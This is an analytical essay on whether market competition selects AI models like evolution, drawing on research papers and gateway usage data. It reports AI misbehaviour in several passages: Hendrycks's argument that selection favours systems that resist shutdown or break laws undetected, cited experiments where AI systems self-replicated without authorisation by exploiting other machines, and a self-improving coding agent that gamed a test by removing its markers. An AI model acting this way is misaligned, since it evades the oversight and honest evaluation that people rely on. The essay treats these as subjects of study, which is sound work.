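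Rivals that can't get the data or the weights can still imitate what they see. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how long this takes. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index to when the open-weight model could be downloaded. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared since.

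Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different index and finds a similar lag, averaging four months since January 2026. These figures cover catching up by any means, including independent discovery, so they don't measure copying alone. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached the same scores privately some time before release.

How far open models lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. This may be because rivals are quickest to copy abilities that everyone can measure. If so, long-horizon competence should spread between companies much more slowly than high benchmark scores, because rivals can't tell which companies have it.

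### Whether imitation is reducing variety

Selection requires differences among systems, and widespread copying could remove them. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found signs that this might happen. They gave two sets of open-ended prompts to 68 models released by 12 providers between March 2023 and July 2026. One set asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, and the other came from real conversations. A separate program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For models from different providers, the average distance between answers about objects fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over the period. For the prompts from real conversations, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

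Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They compared one open-weight model a year from each of five families between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of content and style. Differences between families changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. But each model's own answers to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed.

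The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured similarity differently. When Qiu and colleagues used the same embedding measure as Patel and colleagues, they also found convergence, with the distance between answers falling by 10%. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. Sentence matching agreed better with human judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings). So models may be converging on broad themes while diverging in the details. Qiu and colleagues used mostly small models, and neither study settles whether the most expensive models are converging.

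Embeddings can also exaggerate sameness, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic even when they express different ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models give similar answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. Pairs from the original study passed two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. In a new sample of 750 metaphors for time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% included a river.

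Models may be alike for reasons other than imitation. Fortier and colleagues trace a model's favourite answers to its first stage of training, and most developers train on much of the same public text. Patel and colleagues say their method can't distinguish the effects of distillation from those of shared data or common techniques.

None of this work measures how much models differ in skill, and those differences matter more for premise 1. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, while K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323, so buyers could still act on the gaps. These scores don't settle whether models differ as much in long-horizon competence.

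### Yudkowsky's case against evolving companies

A standard objection to applying evolution outside biology is that most things copy themselves too inaccurately. Yudkowsky (2007) raises it in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, in reply to the claim that natural selection will operate wherever competitors with heritable traits face limited resources. He asks how much selection there would be. Companies compete, fail and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, because the parent's chief executive can't be copied. If the resemblance fades after four generations, at most four generations of selection can accumulate. DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million letters, so a useful gene lasts long enough to spread and for other genes to build on it.

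In a simple model of accumulation, each round of selection adds one step to the average of some trait, and successors keep a fraction $r$ of everything gained so far. The total gain that successors inherit can never exceed $r/(1-r)$ steps. The limit is one step when $r$ = 0.5, four when $r$ = 0.8, and nine when $r$ = 0.9.

The objection doesn't apply to AI models in one respect, because weights can be copied more faithfully than DNA. But perfect copying isn't enough for evolution, which also needs differences that can be passed on. Yudkowsky's other example was a microscopic machine whose instructions are encrypted so that any error makes them useless. Such machines wouldn't evolve because they would have no heritable differences. Copies of K3 have none either, so evolution would have to happen between K3 and its successors, where $r$ depends on the channel and the trait.

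For skills that developers test, $r$ is probably close to 1, because a company that finds its new model worse at coding than the old one can fix it before release. Developers can't make this correction for skills that nobody can test yet. Those skills may survive fine-tuning, as the metaphors did, but when a developer trains a new base model from random parameters, they can persist only through the data and the recipe. None of the studies above measures $r$ for long-horizon planning, and it could well be low.

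Yudkowsky also required many rounds, with a large part of the population replaced each time. By the post's figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread. Even at two months per generation, that would take 128 years for AI models. But commercial advantages can be much larger than 3%, and Model C in the earlier example took nearly the whole market in ten rounds.

The more serious limit is how much information selection provides. Yudkowsky measured this in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Complex features of a company take hundreds of bits to specify. Nearly all of them come from the people who designed the company, and only a handful from bankruptcy. For AI, picking one winner out of 20 models supplies at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so ten rounds supply at most about 43. That is far too little to build a skill like running a company, so engineers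 and gradient descent have to build it.

A few bits can still have large effects. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined self-copying machines with an off switch, one of which loses the switch by mutation. Its descendants would take over after a single step of selection, without evolving any new complex part. In a more encouraging case, the experiment with bracketed code in the previous section, selection adjusted one number in a training recipe and the other changes came from training. A market could likewise raise long-horizon competence without designing it, if some training recipes already produce better planners than others and developers reuse those recipes in the next generation.

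## Whether the selection is blind or directed

Selection for planning is directed when a developer reuses a training recipe because it produces good planners. It is blind with respect to planning when the developer reuses the recipe only because the last model sold well, even though people make every decision. The difference matters because someone with foresight can favour a trait before seeing its results. Most writing on the subject, however, starts from the worry that competition will produce selfish AI.

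### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI systems will tend to be ones that promote their own spread at people's expense. The argument's first premises are that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, because firms, armies and private users adapt them to different jobs under different restrictions; they resemble earlier systems; and some spread faster than others. Being useful helps a system spread, but so do appearing useful, being hard to switch off and controlling resources.

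The next premise is that competition pushes people to give up control. Suppose an AI has written a firm's advertisements for a year without trouble. The firm stops paying someone to check them, then gives the AI a vaguer goal and access to a bank account. Competitors that keep tighter control lose ground. Competition also weakens restrictions on what AIs may do. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it does better wherever undetected lawbreaking is profitable.

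The last premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves under special conditions, such as kinship or repeated dealings, and Hendrycks doesn't expect these to protect people from AI systems much more capable than they are. "Selfish" here means behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not it is intended. An AI that takes over a clerk's job often counts as selfish in this sense.

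That definition is so broad that it nearly guarantees the conclusion. A cheap, honest invoicing program that puts a clerk out of work is selfish in this sense, and so is an agent that lies to its owner, but only the second is alarming. The historical evidence doesn't distinguish between the two cases either. Hendrycks points out that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas nobody fully understands the deep-learning systems that replaced such programs. This shows that developers traded transparency for performance, but not that any system gained by deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

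In an appendix, Hendrycks addresses the objection that people, not nature, select AI systems. He replies that competition largely dictates what people choose. If one developer removes a harmful but profitable trait, another will sell a system that still has it. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". To argue that selection occurs but is weak, a critic must show that adaptation is slow, that there are few different systems, and that there is little competition.

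### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds are now meek and obedient because breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because he starts with a broad definition of selection that includes breeding but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. The difference between blind and directed selection matters for predicting which traits a population will end up with, though not for predicting whether it will evolve.

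Boudry and Friederich take their framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately members copy themselves and how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in a trait make only small differences to success. Populations in one region of the space are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply but produce no new variants. Boudry and Friederich find that AI differs from the textbook case in several ways.

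| Dimension | Textbook case | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination, without foresight | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, sometimes a new design |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rivals and from older systems |
| Control of reproduction | None from outside | Developers, influenced by buyers and regulators |

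Foresight can guide both how variants are made and which ones are kept. Boudry and Friederich consider the second more important. Even if variants arise at random, a population moves towards the aim of whoever decides which ones to keep.

Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. By that test current AI models are domesticated, because companies decide which to train, release and withdraw. They would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since breeders produced the American Bully XL, a dog that can endanger people, and an army could likewise choose the most lethal of its AI systems. An AI that planned its own improvements would not be under blind selection either, because its foresight would guide the choice.

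Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards, and accidents ruin reputations. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The example is quite a good reply to Hendrycks for dangers that everybody notices. It is less reassuring about long-horizon work, because a bad ten-year plan doesn't cause an immediate, public failure.

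Darwin also described an intermediate kind of selection, which he called unconscious, where people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning to change it. Much of the AI market probably works this way. In the earlier example of three coding models, customers deliberately chose accurate code and unintentionally made the average customer's code harder to maintain. That selection was directed for accuracy but blind for maintainability. Whether selection is blind therefore has to be decided separately for each trait, and the answer could differ between long-horizon competence and obedience.

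### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 *PNAS* paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a contained example of an ecosystem. Parasites evolved among its programs. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are gradually moving towards ecosystem evolution. They mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the versions that do well on tests become the parents of later versions.

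In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections to the domestication argument and answers them. *PNAS* published a condensed version as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. Boudry counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding because people wrote the tests. One objection is that farmers select animals for traits that don't affect control, such as the taste of their milk, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people keep control of animals. Boudry responds that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. The comparison is weak because chess programs don't send emails or run code on other people's computers.

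Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that adapts the model may select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack, and "markets can select for time-to-market over safety". Boudry replies that thousands of people with different tastes also bred dogs, and that varied aims make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish in the same way. This seems right about selfishness, but variety doesn't help if none of the buyers can tell which advice will look good in ten years.

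Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that evaluation of complex AI will be "phenotypic". Testers will judge what a system does without knowing how it does it, and so can miss rare disasters. The arithmetic supports this. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it, yet a system with a million uses a day would fail that way ten times a day on average. Failures that take years to appear, which matter more for long-horizon work, are even harder to catch because testing more cases doesn't help.

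In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that animal breeders also judged by outward traits for millennia, without knowing the genetics. That is true, but an aggressive dog usually shows its aggression before its breeder decides whether to breed from it.

Boudry also argues that a language model has nothing to gain from deception, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is doubtful for a commercial product. Customers keep a system while they believe its advice is good, so a system whose failures are hard to notice keeps its customers longer, and its developer has more reason to build on it. Boudry and Friederich argued earlier that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. That doesn't cover this case, because the process starts with ordinary differences in how noticeable each system's mistakes are and needs no intention to deceive.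 This is Hendrycks's point about appearing useful, and the domestication argument is weaker against it than against the claims about power and self-preservation.

Both sides agree that self-replicating AI outside human control would be dangerous, but they differ mainly on how close it is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, though they accept that this isn't yet evolution. In a further letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

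### How much speed direction adds

In November 2026 a mathematical model put numbers on the difference. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, imagine individuals who each choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation one action succeeds for everybody, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. Action *a* succeeds with probability $p$. A lineage whose members choose *a* with probability $f$ grows fastest in the long run when $f = p$, because it then hedges in the right proportion. A lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time that choice failed. Any other $f$ costs the lineage some growth per generation:

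$$\text{loss} = \big[\,p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\,\big] - \big[\,p\ln f + (1-p)\ln(1-f)\,\big]$$

ln is the natural logarithm. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret and measure adaptation by how fast it shrinks. In their numerical example, $p$ suddenly changes from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that is now best, and the rest still choose *a* with probability 0.40.

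In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the rare lineage outgrows the common one. In Lamarckian evolution, the common lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap in each generation and passing on what it has learned. In agent-directed evolution, the common lineage first generates one or more variants, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case. The table gives the average number of generations each process takes to cut regret to 1% of its starting value.

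| Mechanism | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the better lineage starts out rare. Its initial growth advantage is 0.081 per generation, so it needs about ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114 generations, to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If no individual had the right behaviour at the start, it would never appear under Darwinian evolution, since the model has no mutation. Lamarckian evolution can still be slower than Darwinian evolution, taking 223 generations if learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation.

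Selection resembles the Darwinian case when customers move between unchanged models, and is closer to the other two when developers train successors on what they have learned. At two months per generation, 145 generations would take 24 years, 22 would take less than four years, and 6.2 would take about one year. These figures are illustrative, because Lo and Zhao chose the parameters and didn't estimate them from any market. "Agent-directed" is also too strong a label, because the agent decides only how many variants to make. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator immediately knows which one is best.

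Lo and Zhao then drop the assumption that the evaluator is right. If the evaluator favours some other behaviour, the lineage settles on that behaviour, and making more variants only gets it there sooner. Measured progress still looks excellent throughout. They cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which one agent achieved a perfect score on a test for faked tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

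Selection on actual success still corrects the population eventually, because the lineage with the right behaviour keeps growing faster. But the correction is slowest when the evaluator is nearly right. Suppose the evaluator targets 0.55 when the best value is 0.60. Regret quickly falls to about 6% of its initial level, but the right lineage's advantage is then only 0.005 per generation, so it needs about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. A slightly wrong test of planning skill could therefore help a lot early on but leave an error that competition takes very long to remove.

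### Choosing before the results are in

Directed selection can favor long-term competence without waiting for outcomes, but only as well as the chooser can predict them. Suppose buyers rank 20 systems by the predicted quality of their long-run advice, and let $r$ be the correlation between predicted and true quality. If both follow a bell curve, the top-ranked system is on average 1.87$r$ standard deviations better than the mean. If buyers waited ten years for results that showed true quality perfectly, $r$ would be 1 and the gain would be 1.87 standard deviations. A poor prediction with $r$ = 0.1 gives a gain of only 0.19, but buyers could use one every six months, and the 20 rounds in ten years would add up to 3.7.

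So a poor prediction used often can achieve more than a perfect one used rarely. In this example the two break even at $r$ = 0.05. The calculation favors prediction because it assumes that successors inherit the whole gain, that developers keep supplying equally varied systems, and that $r$ stays the same. In practice $r$ would probably fall as developers learned what impresses the predictors. If $r$ is zero, twenty rounds achieve nothing, and if persuasive plans tend to be worse, every round does harm.

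A dog breeder who wants dogs that are still healthy at twelve has to choose the parents at two or three, long before anyone knows how healthy they will be in old age. The breeder can still predict this fairly well, because they can find out how long the grandparents lived, and dogs age in much the same way from one generation to the next. It is harder to predict how well an AI system will carry out a ten-year plan, because AI lineages have hardly any completed ten-year plans to judge from, and a successor may differ from its predecessor far more than a dog differs from its grandparents.

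A manufacturer choosing an AI system to advise on which products to develop can run a month's trial, talk to other customers and have experienced managers read the plans. The managers may well spot a hopeless plan, so $r$ is probably above zero, but nobody can measure it until a good number of plans have produced results. If the manufacturer waits for those results, a rival that buys now gets the savings sooner. The manufacturer also doesn't control how the developer responds to the sale. The developer may not learn whether the customer valued the planning or the price, and so may build on the wrong feature.

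An AI that picks its own successor could compare thousands of candidates and might understand them far better than a breeder understands a dog. Boudry and Friederich are right that this wouldn't be blind selection in their sense. But however intelligent the AI was, it would have to choose without the ten years of results that would show whether a plan worked. If it overrates a certain kind of plan, candidates with the same bias will score well, and the winner will judge the next round. A breeder eventually sees a sick dog and a manufacturer sees its losses, but the AI could go through a hundred successors before the results of the first plan were known.

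## How fast the market replaces one model with another

Several earlier calculations assumed two months per generation of AI models. Market data can test that assumption, but speed can be measured in three ways. Turnover is how often the leading models lose their place to others. The growth rate of a model's share measures how strongly the market currently favours it. Generation time is the time from a model's release to its replacement, and it determines how many rounds of selection fit into a year. A market can be fast on one measure and slow on another. For example, if two equally good models swapped first place every week, turnover would be very high without any selection for better models.

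Most of the public data come from gateways, services that let software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. OpenRouter, the leading gateway, publishes how many tokens each model processes. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs another. Switching models on a gateway takes almost no work, so these figures probably show faster switching than in most of the market.

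### Turnover among the leaders

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's daily figures for 2025. The ten most used models of December 2025 processed about 60% of all tokens on OpenRouter that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 dominated in early and mid-2025 but had negligible shares by December. The paper's 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also reports frequent turnover.

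Programmers switched to new models faster than people who used models for trivia or marketing. Among programmers, the most popular model changed from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time right after the new version's release. In December, the most popular model for trivia and marketing was still an outdated version.

The leaders changed again over the following year. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast first in the week of 1 December 2025, with 652 billion of 5.4 trillion tokens, or 12%. By the week ending 22 November 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 was first with 65 trillion of 210 trillion, or 31%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The next three models, from DeepSeek, Z.AI and Tencent, had a combined 18%. All four came out in 2026. The top nine had 62%, so use was about as concentrated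 as a year earlier, but on very different models. Six of the nine were Chinese, compared with one the year before.

An old model can lose most of its market share without losing any customers. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion in under a year. If Grok 4.1 Fast had kept all of its 652 billion weekly tokens, its share would still have fallen from 12% to 0.3%. Something similar happened with Moonshot's Kimi models after the company released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that within about two weeks K3 was processing 82% of all Kimi tokens on Vercel's gateway, although use of the older Kimi models had fallen only slightly. Total Kimi use had more than quadrupled. This still counts as selection, because fitness is growth relative to the average, but a falling share doesn't show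 that customers were disappointed.

### The growth rate, and a correction for hindsight

Odds are more convenient than shares for measuring the strength of selection. A group with 30% of use has odds of 30 to 70. If its use grows by a constant factor relative to everything else, its odds multiply by that factor each month, whereas its share rises quickly in the middle and slowly near 0% and 100%. For the ten leaders of December 2025:

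$$\frac{0.60/0.40}{0.30/0.70} = 3.5, \qquad \frac{\ln 3.5}{3\ \text{months}} \approx 0.42\ \text{per month}$$

A rate of 0.42 means that the ten models' monthly growth factor was $e^{0.42}$, or about 1.5, times that of all other models combined. Demirer and colleagues also give the ten's share four months before December, which was 20%. Starting from there, the rate is 0.45, so the estimate doesn't depend much on which of the two months we start from. (Starting in February would give an infinite rate, since the models had no use at all.)

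However, Demirer and colleagues picked these ten models because they were on top in December. Any group picked that way will have grown quickly, even in a market where growth is pure luck. For example, suppose 20 identical models each have 5% of the market, and over three months chance doubles the use of ten and halves the use of the other ten. The lucky ten now have 80% of the market, up from 50%, and their odds have multiplied by 4. That is faster than the real leaders grew, even though the models are identical.

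One way to correct for this is to follow a group defined by a trait instead of by its success, such as open-weight models. The table gives their growth rates for several periods, along with the rates for the ten winners and for DeepSeek, which stand out only because they grew.

| Group and gateway | Period | Share of tokens | Rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten of December 2025, OpenRouter | Sept to Dec 2025 | 30% to 60% | +0.42 |
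| Open-weight, OpenRouter | Jan to Aug 2025 | 25% to 45% | +0.13 |
| Open-weight, OpenRouter | Aug to Dec 2025 | 45% to 25% | −0.22 |
| Open-weight, OpenRouter | Dec 2025 to Nov 2026 | 31% to 78% | +0.18 |
| Open-weight, Vercel | April to July 2026 | 11% to 36% | +0.51 |
| DeepSeek, Vercel | April to July 2026 | under 1% to 25% | over +1.1 |

The first three rows use data from Demirer and colleagues, the fourth uses OpenRouter's own figures, and the last two use Vercel's. Counting methods differ slightly between sources. For example, OpenRouter puts the open-weight share at 31% for early December 2025, while Demirer and colleagues put it at 25% for that month.

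Over the longest period, the open-weight rate is 0.18, less than half the winners' 0.42. The open-weight rate is probably a fairer estimate of how fast this market shifts towards a given trait, though it still reflects some hindsight, since nobody would choose open-weight models as the example if their share had stayed flat. A shift can be much faster for a few months, as the Vercel figure shows.

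The change of direction in late 2025 matters more for the argument about markets, because a trait builds up over many rounds only if selection keeps favouring it. Open-weight models gained for seven months, then lost the whole gain in four. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to popular closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1. Open-weight models then gained even more than before. The direction changed because the rivals changed, not because being open-weight became worse and then better, so one new release from a competitor can reverse which models gain.

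A trait that adds only a little to sales spreads far more slowly than the winners do. Suppose some developers have a training recipe that produces better planners, and that it gives their models a tenth of the winners' advantage, or 0.042 a month. Those models would take ln 99/0.042, or about 109 months (nine years), to go from 1% of use to half. The advantage would be hard to detect during that time because swings like those in the table are several times larger.

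### Compared with firms and moths

Even the slower of these rates is high compared with those in manufacturing. Job losses are a common measure of how fast production moves between firms, and about one in ten American manufacturing jobs disappeared in an average year in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the economists Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and Scott Schuh. On OpenRouter, the models outside the December top ten fell from 70% of tokens to 40% in three months, losing more than two-fifths of their share. The comparison is rough, because moving work between factories means hiring people and installing machines, whereas a developer can switch models by changing a name in the code.

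The peppered moth is a classic case of strong selection in a wild animal. Around Manchester in the nineteenth century, the dark form went from rare to almost universal in about fifty years. In 1924 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that dark moths must have left about 50% more offspring than pale ones. The species has one generation a year, so the dark form's advantage was ln 1.5, or about 0.41, a year, ignoring the details of inheritance. The leading AI models had almost exactly the same advantage per month. The open-weight rate of 0.18 a month is 2.1 a year, about five times the moth's.

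Selection on the moths, however, favored dark wings for fifty years, because the trees stayed sooty and dark wings hid the moths on them. Selection on AI models is faster, but nothing in the usage data so far resembles such long, constant pressure on one trait.

### Generation time

Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, reports that the average frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) keeps its lead for 41 days. Leads lasted much longer in the early years, when GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each stayed on top for roughly a year on the index that Demirer and colleagues use, which combines eight benchmarks.

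Many of the recent changes of leader are small, however, and few customers would notice a half-point lead in their work. Tunguz, in *Model Release Exhaustion*, counts only steps of at least three points on the index and finds a median gap of about three and a half months between them.

A new leader also usually comes from another company, so the 41 days aren't a generation time in the sense used here. Within one lineage, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro exactly 100 days after releasing K3. At that pace, ten years would contain about 36 generations, which is fewer than the 60 possible at two months each but still a large number.

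Customers drop models on a similar timescale. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that models on Vercel's gateway had a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic ran on models less than two months old. At that rate, a model would keep about 5% of its share after six months. Vercel's July data suggest a slower decline. That month, 19% of tokens ran on models that the gateway had already offered six months earlier, which would mean a half-life of about eleven weeks if shares fell at a constant rate. Turnover may have sped up between July and November. Alternatively, models may lose most of their users early and keep the rest for a long time, which fits the data on individual users below.

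Models usually stay available after they lose popularity. Demirer and colleagues counted 651 models that had appeared on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 253 in January, and noted that developers had withdrawn fewer of them than one might expect. About 1.8 new models a day went live there during 2026. Users therefore have many models to choose from, and most old models decline because new work goes to other models, often well before developers withdraw the old ones.

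### What slows replacement

Trying a new model is so easy that many teams do it immediately. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that within 24 hours, TypeSafe AI's Jev reached more than twice the share of teams that any other recent launch reached on its first day. Those teams can't have known much about how good Jev was, or anything about its long-run results.

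Most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within the first month, according to Tunguz (2025), an investor who analysed OpenRouter's charts. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40% to 50%, while GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1 kept 25% to 35%. After five months, models retain between just under 10% and about 40% of a starting group of users. Tunguz compares this with roughly 80% for Facebook and Instagram and 90% for business software, though the software figure is an assumption that Tunguz calls aggressive.

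*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) found that some models on OpenRouter have a group of early users who stay far longer than those who arrive later. It calls this the Glass Slipper effect, after Cinderella. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* attributes it to some developers having a task that no existing model can do and testing each new release on it. Most releases fail. When one works, the developers build their product around it and have little reason to look further.

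Loyal users slow down replacement, but they could also help the market select for long-horizon competence, because a customer who stays with a model for two years can see how its advice turned out. But these users stay because the model passed a test that gave quick results, so their loyalty isn't evidence that it plans well.

A model's share can also stay stable while nearly all of its customers change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came back to Vercel's gateway on 1 July 2026 after a three-week suspension under export controls. Its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before.

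Many firms rely on a single model. Demirer and colleagues used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still put more than 90% of their use on one model. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were testing alternatives to their main model.

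Vercel's customers look much less settled. Among thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models from one month to the next, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average and that users of open models show no loyalty to particular companies. The Azure data come from a different kind of customer and are a year older, so part of the gap may be a real change over time. The two findings are also compatible, because a firm can run 95% of its work on one model and still replace that model every few months, in which case concentrated use doesn't slow selection.

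A new model often takes most of its users from its own predecessor. On OpenRouter, each new Claude Sonnet model mainly displaced earlier Sonnets and had little effect on the use of other companies' models. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash held first and second place for five weeks in a row in autumn 2026. When customers move from one Sonnet to the next, the leading model changes but Anthropic's share doesn't. As with K3 and K3.1 Pro, this is selection among models but not among lineages. Some of the turnover among models is therefore developers updating their products. Other models, such as Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, became very popular without immediately displacing any particular model.

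Measured by tokens, companies don't change places much more slowly than models. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Anthropic peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google reached just over 40% by midyear. On Vercel's gateway, Google fell from nearly 40% of tokens in April 2026 to 11% in July. DeepSeek rose from under 1% to 17% in one month, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index June 2026* (2026).

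Companies rarely disappear, though. The number of closed-model developers on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025. A company that loses the lead usually still exists six months later. It can apply what it learned from a failure to its next release and win back the lead.

### Tokens or money

Which models lead depends on whether we count tokens or spending. In the week of 23 November 2026, open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of the spending. If that share were exactly three-quarters, a closed-model token would have cost on average about eleven times as much as an open-weight one. The pattern is the same on Vercel's gateway. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models had 56% of its tokens and 14% of estimated spending in August. When DeepSeek's share of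 tokens jumped to 17%, its share of spending stayed near 1%.

Spending has also been steadier than token use. Anthropic took more than 60% of the spending on Vercel's gateway in every month that Vercel measured up to July 2026, even though the open-weight share of tokens more than tripled between April and July. The four largest frontier companies together took at least 93% of spending for seven months, and their share fell only to 89% in July. Spending may be starting to shift, however. The open-weight share of spending more than doubled in July, to 8.6%, and most of that growth came from Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.2.

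Whether spending or use is the better measure depends on how a model leads to later ones. A closed-model company pays for its next training run partly out of revenue, so spending is probably a better guide to whether it will keep releasing models. For an open-weight model, heavy use can matter more than income, since other developers fine-tune popular models and copy their methods. A company with rich investors or a profitable parent can also keep releasing models that earn little.

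Token counts also give extra weight to use by agents, which resend their earlier instructions, files and results to the model at each step. In October 2026, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, and the average request from a person about 3,500. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending, but only 21% of requests. If one model finishes a task in 20 steps and another takes 40, the second uses at least twice as many tokens. It therefore looks more successful by token share, at least until customers notice the higher cost and switch.

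### Customers outside the gateways

OpenRouter covers a small and unusual part of the market. In late 2025 it processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's service for developers processed 8.6 trillion, according to a16z's *State of AI*. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter did all year. OpenRouter has grown a lot since then, but its figures still exclude companies' direct sales, cloud platforms, models that firms run on their own machines, and consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

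OpenRouter's users also differ from the average customer. They are disproportionately young companies that build apps, and programming made up nearly half of use in late 2025. Many presumably chose a gateway because they wanted to switch models easily. Some developers offer their models free for a time, or test them there under a false name before release. Both practices can cause sudden jumps in use that end when the offer or test does. For these reasons, a rate of 0.42 or even 0.18 a month probably overstates how fast the whole market moves.

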